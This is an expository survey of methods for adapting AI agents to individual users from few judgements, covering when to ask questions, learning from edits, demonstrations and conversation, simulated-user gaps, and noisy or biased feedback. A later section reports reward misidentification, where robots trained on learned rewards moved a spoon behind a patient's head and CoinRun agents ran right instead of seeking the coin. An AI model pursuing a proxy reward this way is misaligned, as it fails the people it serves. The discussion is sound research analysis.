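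Memory, by contrast, makes asking more worthwhile. If the agent remembers the answer about the order, it saves 0.6 at every breakfast, which makes up for the penalty of asking by the second breakfast. ADAPT doesn't count this benefit, because every task starts with a user the agent knows nothing about. A broad question can also settle several preferences at once. For example, one ADAPT user is vegan, and a question about diet could settle the separate items on the list for eggs, milk, cheese and yoghurt.

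Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models, with a general formula from decision theory:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

V(b) is the expected benefit of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b, and b_y is what the agent would believe after answer y. The language model estimates all the probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. PReF chose questions by how uncertain the model was, whereas in this formula uncertainty matters only if an answer could change what the agent does.

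In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess animals, for a reward of 1, and diagnose diseases from real patients' conversations, for a reward of 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01. Dong and colleagues also tried various fixed numbers of questions and confidence thresholds, and the best of these alternatives scored 3.65. But with a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. Asking would not lower an agent's score on average if its probabilities were accurate, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The model's probabilities were probably wrong, and Dong and colleagues found them less reliable for diseases than for animals.

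Someone also has to choose a value for c to use the method. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that measuring how much a question really burdens a person is an open problem.

### What people think of being asked

Some evidence on that burden predates these systems. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The paper calls this generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 either made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. The tasks for the 388 participants, including those in comparison groups, were about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address.

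Participants generally found an interview no more demanding than writing out their preferences, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written preferences in all three areas, though the study was too small to establish this for the one about stealing bread. This may be partly because people don't describe their own preferences very well. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

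People who accept five minutes of questions in a paid study may not accept ten questions before breakfast, and people differ in how much they want to be consulted. The manager who reads half-page reports might prefer her assistant to decide everything and tell her afterwards. An agent could learn c as it learns other preferences.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this from a single earlier conversation. It defines 31 ways in which a user may want an agent to behave. Some users want to confirm every action, others want to approve a batch at once, and others want no confirmations. Other preferences cover whether the agent should ask for missing details together or one by one, and whether it should retry quietly after an error. GPT-4.1 plays a user with one of these preferences and shows it only through behaviour, for example by getting impatient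 when asked for confirmation.

Four models did the tasks with and without a sample conversation. Language models then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each agent's conduct suited the user:

| Model | Without the sample | With the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.14 | 4.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.98 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

The models adapted more easily to how much of their work a user wanted to see than to how much initiative the user wanted them to take. The sample conversation may not account for all of this adaptation, because the agents that received it were also told to infer the user's preferences and avoid unnecessary interaction. Giving some agents the same instructions with a different user's conversation would have separated the two effects. The same four models also served as the judges. When five volunteers rated 20 of the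 conversations, their scores for this measure correlated fairly well with the judges' (0.75), but the volunteers were onlookers who had not been interrupted themselves.

### From simulated users to people

ADAPT and PrefIx both depend on language models behaving like users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested that assumption in customer service. They had 451 people work through 165 airline and shop tasks with an agent, then gave the same tasks and agent to 31 simulated users.

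The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose simulators overstated how well the agent worked with people. They offered more details unprompted, stayed polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. As a judge, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale.

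Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the language model that simulates the user could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than Reflection-DPO's whole advantage over ReAct. (Patel and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user for every method, which should remove some of this effect from their comparison.) In a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately.

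These findings come from customer service and may not apply in full to a kitchen. Still, ADAPT's likely errors mostly favour agents that ask questions. Its users are given their preferences in writing, while real people sometimes discover what they want only when they see it, like the participant with the .edu address. ADAPT also doesn't lower an agent's score for asking many questions. It is therefore decent evidence that existing models ask too little to find out what someone wants, but poor evidence about how many questions a person would tolerate. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on simulated users first, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. In tests of an agent like this one, those people should be free to stop answering its questions.

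## Agents adapted to thirty professionals over twenty tasks each

ADAPT's simulated users could only answer questions. Someone who works with an agent on a real document also rewrites its sentences, changes its plan and tells it what it got wrong, and will probably make many of the same corrections next week. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can learn from these corrections. Their framework, TAHI, updates the agent after each session to improve its first draft for the next task. Thirty people completed 20 tasks each, for 600 sessions in total.

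### Twenty sessions with each person

Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students in computer science. They wrote abstracts for research papers, given each paper's title and introduction. The other fifteen had professional experience in data analysis, in fields such as healthcare and engineering, and made charts as web pages. Wang and colleagues based all the tasks on prize-winning conference papers from 2025.

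In each domain, five people worked with an agent that adapted through notes in its input, five with one that adapted through its weights, and five with one that never changed. So only 20 of the 30 people had an agent that learned while they used it. The other 10 people's sessions provided data for later experiments.

The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba. It proposed a plan and wrote a draft, and the participant could then respond in four ways:

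- change the steps of the plan
- edit the text directly, or drag parts of a chart to a better place
- send the agent a message
- change the criteria for grading the work.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the first list of criteria and updated it after each round to reflect what the participant had done. If someone removed the dashes from an abstract, for example, the list might gain a rule against dashes. Participants could correct both the list and the pass-or-fail marks. They repeated the cycle until they had no more changes to request. Each task produced a first draft, a final version and a final list of criteria.

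### Learning through notes or weights

In the notes condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns a person's actions into a written memory and written skills. The memory contains facts and preferences, such as a liking for bold chart titles, and the skills describe procedures, such as the order in which to write an abstract. The agent reads both before the next task, and the person can edit them.

In the weights condition, the system trains a small add-on to the model with DPO, using the final version as the preferred output and the first draft as the rejected one. Because the final version took several rounds to reach, the system first merges the edits into a single step and leaves out actions such as reading files. The training prompt contains only the original instruction, so the agent learns to produce the final version without the feedback that led to it. Twenty sessions supply only 20 pairs, so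 the system also samples new drafts during training and pairs each one with the final version for that task.

Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, with the score on the criteria as part of the reward. The agent's attempts kept scoring around 30 to 40%, and it rarely produced a better one that training could reinforce. DPO doesn't have this problem because the person and the agent have already produced the better version together.

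### Better first drafts

In the main test, a grading program applied the person's final criteria to the agent's first draft for each task, which the agent wrote before the person had commented on that task. The program also graded the final version and an unadapted agent's draft for the same task by those criteria. Wang and colleagues also gave each agent 30 held-out tasks from other papers, with no human feedback. The table shows the percentage of criteria met.

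| Adaptation and task | Unadapted draft | Adapted draft | Final version | Held-out, unadapted | Held-out, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, abstracts | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Notes, charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Weights, charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

In every row, adaptation closed about half the gap between the unadapted draft and the final version. All the gains are statistically significant, but the tests treat the 100 tasks in each row as independent even though they come from only five people, so the results give little idea of how well the method would work for a sixth person.

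The paper reports gains as relative increases. The largest, 20.9% for weight adaptation on charts, doesn't match its table, where the scores rise from 69.0 to 81.1, an increase of 17.5%.

The table doesn't show whether notes or weights work better, because different people tested them. The same unadapted agent scored 77.0 on charts by one group's criteria and 69.0 by the other's. Weights produced a larger gain on charts than notes did (12.1 points, compared with 9.9), but this could easily come from the difference between the groups.

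When running, the agents with adapted weights needed 63% fewer input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than the agents with notes for abstracts, and 88% fewer for charts. The agents with notes also wrote 20% more than the unadapted agent for abstracts and 6% more for charts. Most of the extra text was in messages to the user, which were more than twice as long.

Feedback other than messages mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues built notes from the sessions with the unchanging agent, once from everything the participants did and once from their messages alone. Notes from everything raised scores by 4.1 points for abstracts and 9.2 for charts, while notes from messages alone raised them by 1.1 and 1.6. Part of this difference may arise because the second set of notes left out, among other actions, the participants' changes to the criteria, which reveal almost exactly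 what the test will measure.

The agents were best at learning preferences that a person can state as a rule. In writing, they picked up 70 to 74% of what participants wanted in terminology and in surface conventions, such as word limits, but only 42 to 43% for problem framing and for context, such as which details an abstract should include. With charts, they met 94% of the requirements for a working web page, but only 40% of what people wanted from colour, including what to highlight, with one kind of adaptation and 50% with the other. A rule such as "under 250 words" applies to every abstract, while the right detail to mention depends on the paper, so agents can learn much less about it from 20 examples. The agents learned largely the same lessons through notes as through weights.

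### Criteria that came from the sessions

Wang and colleagues had good reason to take the criteria from the sessions. When a language model wrote criteria from the task instruction alone, the unadapted agent's first drafts met 98.3% of them for abstracts and 88.7% for charts, yet people then revised those drafts heavily. The same drafts met 82.3% of the criteria from the sessions for abstracts and 66.4% for charts.

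But the participants developed these criteria while correcting the adapted agent's draft, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Participants could turn anything they disliked in that draft into a criterion, which the draft would fail but the unadapted agent's draft might pass. This would make the gain look too small. On the other hand, people tend to keep much of the draft they start from, so some criteria may describe features that the adapted agent introduced. The first criteria in each session also followed the adapted agent's plan. Both effects would make the gain look too large.

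Another problem affects only the agents with notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the notes and the scoring criteria, so these agents could gain points by following Claude's interpretation of a person even where it was wrong.

Nobody revised drafts for the held-out tasks, so these tasks avoid the bias from revising one agent's draft. On them, the weight-adapted agents eliminated 42% of the unadapted agent's failures on abstracts and 36% on charts. This is good evidence that the improvement is real. The weight-adapted agents had never read Claude's notes, but Claude did write the held-out criteria, based on each person's earlier criteria and a general list the person had written. The participants never judged the held-out work themselves, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred it.

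### How much of the improvement is personal

An agent could do better on these tests by learning what any good abstract needs. To separate this from personal taste, Wang and colleagues compared the criteria different people arrived at for the same task. They called a criterion shared if more than 60% of the other participants' lists covered it, and personal otherwise. About 69% of the criteria were shared.

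| Adaptation and task | Gain on shared criteria | Gain on personal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, abstracts | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Notes, charts | 6.1 | 19.6 |
| Weights, abstracts | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Weights, charts | 8.8 | 13.8 |

The gains were larger on personal criteria, but there were fewer of those. When each gain is weighted by the share of criteria it applies to, personal criteria appear to account for about 90% of the improvement on abstracts with notes and 70% with weights. On charts, they appear to account for 57% with notes and 39% with weights.

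These proportions are rough, partly because the 60% rule counts a preference as personal even if half the participants share it. Some of the shared criteria may also reflect Claude's habits more than professional standards, because Claude wrote the first list for everyone.

The most direct test would have been to give each participant an agent adapted to someone else. The closest thing in the paper is an attempt to build one agent for everyone from the sessions of several people. On charts, the combined agents beat the unadapted one by 1.1 to 3.3 points, not far below the 2.2 and 5.0 points that individual adaptation gained on held-out tasks. On abstracts, the results ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 1.0, while individual adaptation gained 3.3 and 5.0. This fits the estimate that the improvement was mostly personal for abstracts and more mixed for charts. (The combined agents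 learned from people who had used the unchanging agent, which may have put them at a disadvantage.)

### Edits and demonstrations

TAHI relies on a special interface and on people who are willing to use it. A simpler source of feedback is the editing that people do anyway before they send a draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which the agent tries to minimise the total amount of editing over time. Their method, CIPHER, stores what it learns as short descriptions:

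1. It finds the five past documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the preference it noted for each.
2. A language model merges these notes into one description and uses it to write the draft.
3. The user edits the draft. If the changes are small, the system keeps the description. Otherwise the model writes a new one that explains the edits.

In the main test, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. For example, this user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia articles and a children's story for news. Over 200 documents per task, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

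Looking up similar documents was essential, because methods that learned a single preference for everything produced summaries that needed more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing. The manager's assistant would have the same problem if it applied her taste for half-page sales reports to contracts. CIPHER's notes were also far from perfect, since summaries from an agent that knew the true preferences needed only a fifth as much editing. In a small test, seven human judges favoured CIPHER's summaries in 11 of 15 comparisons with a system that read past edits directly.

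The explanation in step 3 is a guess, and a wrong guess will affect later drafts. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), avoids the guess by training on the person's text itself. It needs fewer than ten examples, which can be edited drafts or original writing. It assumes that the person's text is better than anything the model writes for the same request, so seven examples with ten model drafts for each produce 70 comparisons without further work by the person.

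DITTO first trains the model briefly to imitate the examples, then applies DPO to the comparisons and repeats the process with new drafts from the updated model. Most comparisons set the person's text against current drafts, and some set it against older ones. One in ten ranks a newer draft above an older one, on the assumption that the model is improving. In one test, using only drafts from the start of training lowered DITTO's win rate from 70% to 57%.

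Sixteen people tested DITTO on emails. Each supplied four examples, two for each of two tasks, and then compared outputs for two other tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Training to imitate the examples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | 46.9% |
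| GPT-4 with no personal information | 27.3% |

DITTO achieved this with Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's earlier training gave it a style that a few examples in the prompt could not override. Newer models may adapt their style more easily. When participants wrote their examples from GPT-4's drafts, they typically changed nearly half of the text.

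A demonstration can also teach an agent a task, such as how to use an unfamiliar website. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) recorded people's actions and screenshots on new sites. They put one demonstration in GPT-4o's prompt. They trained CogAgent, an open model, first with a simplified form of MAML, which Hejna and Sadigh used to prepare their reward models, and then on two demonstrations from each new site.

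On unfamiliar sites in Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, one demonstration raised the success rate of the best GPT-4o agent from 15.9% to 23.1%. CogAgent reached 17.0% with one demonstration, compared with 12.4% after ordinary training on more than three times as many tasks. No version reached 25%, and using up to ten demonstrations helped only slightly more than using one. These are 2024 models, so the gains are more informative than the success rates. One demonstration may cover most of what is particular to a site. The remaining failures came especially from long tasks and complex layouts.

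### Replies that the user would have written anyway

People give even more feedback in conversation. When someone writes "make it shorter", the message shows what was wrong with the previous answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such messages into training with a method called SDPO. The system shows the model the original request again, this time together with the user's later message, and calculates how this changes the probability of each token in the answer the model had given:

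$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, and y_i is the answer's i-th token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. If the probability of "water" was 60% before the model saw the complaint and 3% after, A is about −3, and training makes "water" less likely at that point in the answer. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing from the message.

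Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations from many users, which modestly improved most general test scores. To test personalisation, they used a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers suited to beginners. The adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model did when given a full description of the user in its prompt. But the same language model played the user and judged the answers, so this is weaker evidence than the DITTO study, which used real people.

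Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use follow-up requests without any training. Their system records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, for the first answer in a conversation (h_0) and for a later answer that takes the user's requests into account (h_1). It averages the differences over S conversations and adds the result to the activations z whenever the model writes for that user:

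$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}), \qquad z' = z + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the change. Averaging should keep requests that the user makes repeatedly and mostly cancel out corrections that concern only one topic.

The test used 40 simulated users with 60 conversations each. On new topics, the best setting raised the Elo rating of an 8-billion-parameter model by 241 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 250. Elo ratings are computed from wins and losses, as in chess, and a lead of this size corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

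*UPSHIFT* also includes the control that TAHI lacks. The researchers tested five of the users with other users' vectors, and a user's own vector beat them by only 32 to 105 points. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from changes that suited simulated users in general. The users' preferences are also doubtful, because the researchers built the users from LinkedIn profiles, which describe careers but not how someone likes questions answered. They had to have one language model invent those preferences and another guess them when judging the answers.

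### Whether to adapt the input or the weights

Weight adaptation did better in several of these studies' tests, but few of the tests isolate the effect of where the lesson is stored. TAHI used different people for the two conditions, and DITTO's user study prompted a different model from the one it trained. Shaikh and colleagues also compared training and prompting on the same model, Mistral 7B, using seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, while Mistral with the texts in its prompt won 44% of its own.

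In *COPE*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of training the model from the effect of how the system stores what it knows about each user. They simulated 256 users who each made 51 requests and gave feedback on only some of the answers. COPE trains one model for all users and a separate set of numbers for each user. The system places these numbers before the request, where a written profile would normally go. When a user gives no feedback on an answer, the model predicts the score the user would have given and learns from that.

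With feedback on a quarter of the answers, the results out of 10 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.36 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 3.57 |
| Written profile, with the shared model trained | 4.45 |
| COPE | 4.58 |
| COPE with past interactions in the prompt | 5.08 |

Training the shared model improved on the written profile by 0.88 points, while replacing the profile with learned numbers added only 0.13. Most of the benefit came from teaching the model to use information about its users, as in FSPO, and little came from the form of that information. Adding past interactions to the prompt gained another half a point, so the two approaches work better together than either does alone.

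Gao and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving the model's weights unchanged. Training separately for each of millions of users is expensive, even with small add-ons, and can invalidate the safety tests done before the model's release. Notes are also easier to correct, because a user can read them and delete a mistake. A user can't delete a wrong lesson from the weights this way, but further feedback may reverse it. In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model quickly adapted.

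## What wrong answers do to a small sample

An agent that learns quickly from a few judgements will also learn quickly from any that are mistaken. Two careless answers out of ten make up a fifth of the evidence. In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such mistakes matter by reversing some of a simulated user's choices.

### Steering a model as it writes

T-POP leaves the language model's weights alone and changes which token it picks at each step. A small reward model scores the text so far with each candidate token added, and T-POP picks the token v with the highest total:

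$$\text{score}(v) = \pi(v \mid y) + \omega\, r(y, v)$$

Here π is the probability that the language model assigns to v after the text y, r is the reward model's score, and ω sets the steering strength. Qu and colleagues set ω to 1. Suppose the language model assigns "because" a probability of 50% and a full stop 30%. If the reward model scores them 0.1 and 0.4, the total is 0.6 for "because" and 0.7 for the full stop, so the sentence ends there.

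The reward model starts with no knowledge of the user and learns from each request:

1. T-POP writes two answers. The first follows the formula above. The second adds a bonus for tokens that lead to text about which the reward model is uncertain. The bonus is proportional to √(gᵀV⁻¹g), the same form as PReF's measure of uncertainty. V records what earlier pairs have covered, and g measures how differently the two answers depend on the reward model's weights.
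2. The user picks one of the answers.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.

In the tests, GPT-4o played a user with a one-line preference, such as "answers as concise as possible", and made 100 choices. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored how well the answers fitted the preference. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards concise answers, the score rose from 0.39 without steering to 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 by the end. Amulet, a rival method that collects no comparisons, scored 0.67. After 20 rounds, T-POP scored 0.64 with the uncertainty bonus and 0.51 when the second answer was random.

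### Reversed choices that did little harm

Qu and colleagues then reversed each choice with a fixed probability before the reward model saw it:

| Chance of reversal | Choices reversed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.656 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.656 |
| 20% | 17 | 0.651 |
| 30% | 37 | 0.649 |
| 50% | 49 | 0.610 |
| 70% | 68 | 0.553 |
| 90% | 89 | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward model | none | 0.451 |

The paper concludes that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, but the result at 50% noise makes this hard to accept. If each choice has a 50% chance of being reversed, the recorded choices are random and carry no information about what the user wants. Yet T-POP still scored 0.610, keeping more than three quarters of its gain over the untrained reward model. That part of the gain can't have come from the user's preferences, unless the 51 choices left intact happened to be the most informative ones.

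The result at 90% suggests the same thing. With 90% of the choices reversed, the user appears to prefer the longer answer nearly every time, so learning from those choices should have lowered the conciseness score below 0.451, but it stayed slightly above. The choices did have some effect, since the score fell steadily as reversals rose from 50% to 90%, but training also seems to have raised the score in a way that didn't depend on them. Qu and colleagues give no error bars, so the obvious next step would be to repeat the 50% run several times.

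A hundred choices can also include many mistakes and still be useful. A choice that is wrong 30% of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice that is always right. A hundred such choices carry up to 12 bits, which is plenty to tell whether someone likes short answers, while ten carry up to 1.2 bits, barely enough to settle one yes-or-no question.

Qu and colleagues also tested concentrating the reversals in one third of the session. The score was 0.645 when the reversals came early, 0.643 when they came in the middle and 0.656 when they came late. The researchers infer that consistency matters most in the early and middle rounds, which is plausible, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

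### Slips, biases and coincidences

Reversing choices at random imitates only random slips, which are just one way an honest person's feedback can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two possible goals, as the manager's assistant did, but assumes that each choice matches the person's real goal 90% of the time. Each choice then changes the odds by a factor of nine. Three choices that favor the same goal give odds of 729 to 1, while two for one goal and one for the other give only 9 to 1.

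The agent's confidence depends on the assumption that the person's choices are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, three choices that agree justify odds of about 13 to 1. The agent will be wrong in about one such case in 14, although it calculates one in 730. More answers help in this case. At 70% accuracy, the majority of three choices is right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time.

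When a person's answers are systematically biased, more of them make the agent more confident in the wrong goal. A reader may be better served by short answers but always pick the longer of two shown side by side because it looks more thorough. After three choices, the same agent gives odds of 729 to 1 that he wants long answers, and after ten, about 3.5 billion to 1. Even if he picks the longer answer only seven times out of ten, the odds for the wrong goal are 6,561 to 1 after ten choices and 43 million to 1 after twenty.

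*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of error damages an agent's conclusions far more than the errors themselves do. In one example, a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. An agent that assumes people plan far ahead but sometimes make mistakes concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. An agent that knew about the person's limited foresight would not draw this conclusion. In some cases, knowing about an irrationality even made the person's goal easier to infer.

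An agent can also learn the wrong goal when every answer is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons, which a script generated from the true reward. One robot had to feed a patient. In most of the recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward this backward movement. After training on that reward, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and even behind it.

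| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The accuracy was high because the new comparisons came from the same kind of recordings, in which the wrong feature still worked. Training then led the robots to behaviour the recordings hardly covered. The reaching robot, for example, folded its arm and spun.

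*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and compares it with the behaviour of agents in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, which was the goal.

Even the smallest dataset that Tien and colleagues used had 780 comparisons. With only a few comparisons, coincidences add to the problem. Suppose that two drafts differ in 20 irrelevant ways, such as which one uses a heading, and that each difference is equally likely to favour either draft. After three comparisons, an average of 2.5 of these will match the person's choices perfectly. After ten, the average is 0.02. More comparisons therefore rule out coincidences quickly, but they don't rule out a feature that always accompanies the right one, like the backward movement of the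 spoon. To rule out that kind of feature, the agent needs comparisons in which the two features favour different options.

Random slips make this confusion worse. When Tien and colleagues reversed 10% of the answers, the reward models still predicted new comparisons well, but the robots' performance fell sharply. The same rate of reversal had no visible effect on T-POP. One reason may be that the robots could do whatever scored highest, while T-POP considers only the language model's 40 most likely next tokens for each of the two responses, so a bad reward model can't push it far from ordinary text.

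### When goals and errors predict the same behaviour

It would be natural to let the agent learn a person's biases along with the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

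$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can explain any policy if it is paired with the right planner, the procedure that turns rewards into choices. A reader who always picks the longer answer may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and always choose the opposite of what he wants, or have no preference and pick the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so more choices cannot distinguish them. The proof applies even to an agent that already knows what the person would do in every situation.

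Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, an account with the correct goals and biases is about as simple as one that reverses both, because the reversal adds little more than two minus signs:

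$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Simplicity may even favour a wrong account. A correct one has to include a great deal of detail about human error, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that people will pay for chocolate. An account on which people want exactly what they do needs none of that. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step and do not prove it.)

Asking the person directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the reply is another piece of behaviour. The agent still has to assume that it is roughly sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and observe that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and what mistakes that person is making.

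The usual reply is that fairly weak assumptions are enough in practice. If people are better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the reader who always chooses against his own wishes. The Bradley-Terry model and every method built on it already make this assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) went further and tried to learn biases from data while keeping the learned planner close to optimal. It reports that this might work, though its algorithms assume that a person has the same bias across many tasks.

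This reply works well for the extreme cases. It works less well for a reader whose only fault is being impressed by long answers, because he is close to rational in most other ways. An agent would need to know something about that particular bias.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate an agent's model of people has to be for the agent to infer a person's goal from demonstrations. For tasks with continuous actions, they proved that a person can differ from the agent's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still lead the agent to infer a badly wrong goal. But the proof requires the person to behave oddly at exactly the actions the agent happens to observe, which is unlikely in real life.

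Their second result rules out such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes that person switch to vanilla. The expected error then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

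The left-hand side is the squared distance between the inferred goal and the true one. On the right, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the person's real behaviour π* is from the agent's model of it, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared distance.

Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the agent's model of a player came to how these people flew, the better the agent estimated the pad's position.

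The result is more encouraging for agents with plenty of data than for few-shot adaptation. The proof assumes that an agent with a perfect model of the person would recover the true goal from the data it has, and three answers are rarely enough for that. The assumption also fails for the reader who always picks the longer answer, because his choices don't depend on his goal.

### Which remedies help

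Letting people skip a pair means they don't have to guess, and it helped when Hejna and Sadigh's users faced clips that looked identical. But it matters which pairs people skip. Tien and colleagues simulated users who skipped every pair in which both clips were bad, which left the reward model no such pairs to learn from. The robots performed much worse, although the reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as it was without skipping.

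A skip also contains information that most methods discard. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat "about equal or unsure" as an answer in its own right, with this probability:

$$P(\text{equal}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{-1} - s)$$

Here s is the gap between the two scores, and the thresholds ζ mark how large the gap must be before people state a preference. With thresholds at 1 and −1, a person answers "unsure" 46% of the time when the scores are equal and 10% of the time when the gap is 3, so the answer is decent evidence of a near tie. The method learns these thresholds from data, along with others for grades such as "slightly better", and predicts the grade to within one step about 85% of the time. But a new user may mean something different by "unsure", and a handful of answers is too few to detect the difference.

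An agent that assumes a higher error rate is more cautious, but it has to ask more questions. To become 99% sure which of two goals is right, it needs about four answers on average if each is 90% reliable, and about fifteen if each is 70% reliable. The agent can't easily find out which rate applies. Someone who answers wrongly 10% of the time will contradict herself on 18% of repeated questions, compared with 42% for someone who answers wrongly 30% of the time. Over five repeated questions, that is about one contradiction compared with two.

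Asking the same question more than once can correct occasional mistakes. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. But a person with a consistent bias will repeat it and look perfectly reliable. Swapping the order of the two outputs can expose a habit of choosing whichever comes first, but not a preference for longer ones. Singh and colleagues used this swap to screen their language-model judge.

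A stronger prior protects the agent from both slips and biases. The manager's assistant, for example, would be less swayed by three short drafts if most people it had met preferred detail. But a stronger prior also makes the agent slower to learn a person's goal when that goal really is unusual.

Pooling feedback from people with similar tastes can give a better prior. Kim and colleagues, who sort robot users into groups, first train part of the reward model on recordings of movement without the users' labels, so that wrong labels can't distort that part. Each group's reward model then learns mainly from its own members' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's to keep small groups stable. When labels were few and noisy, the resulting policies served simulated users better overall than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, and Kim and colleagues report that this held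 at several noise levels. Pooling averages out individual mistakes, but a bias shared by the whole group would remain.

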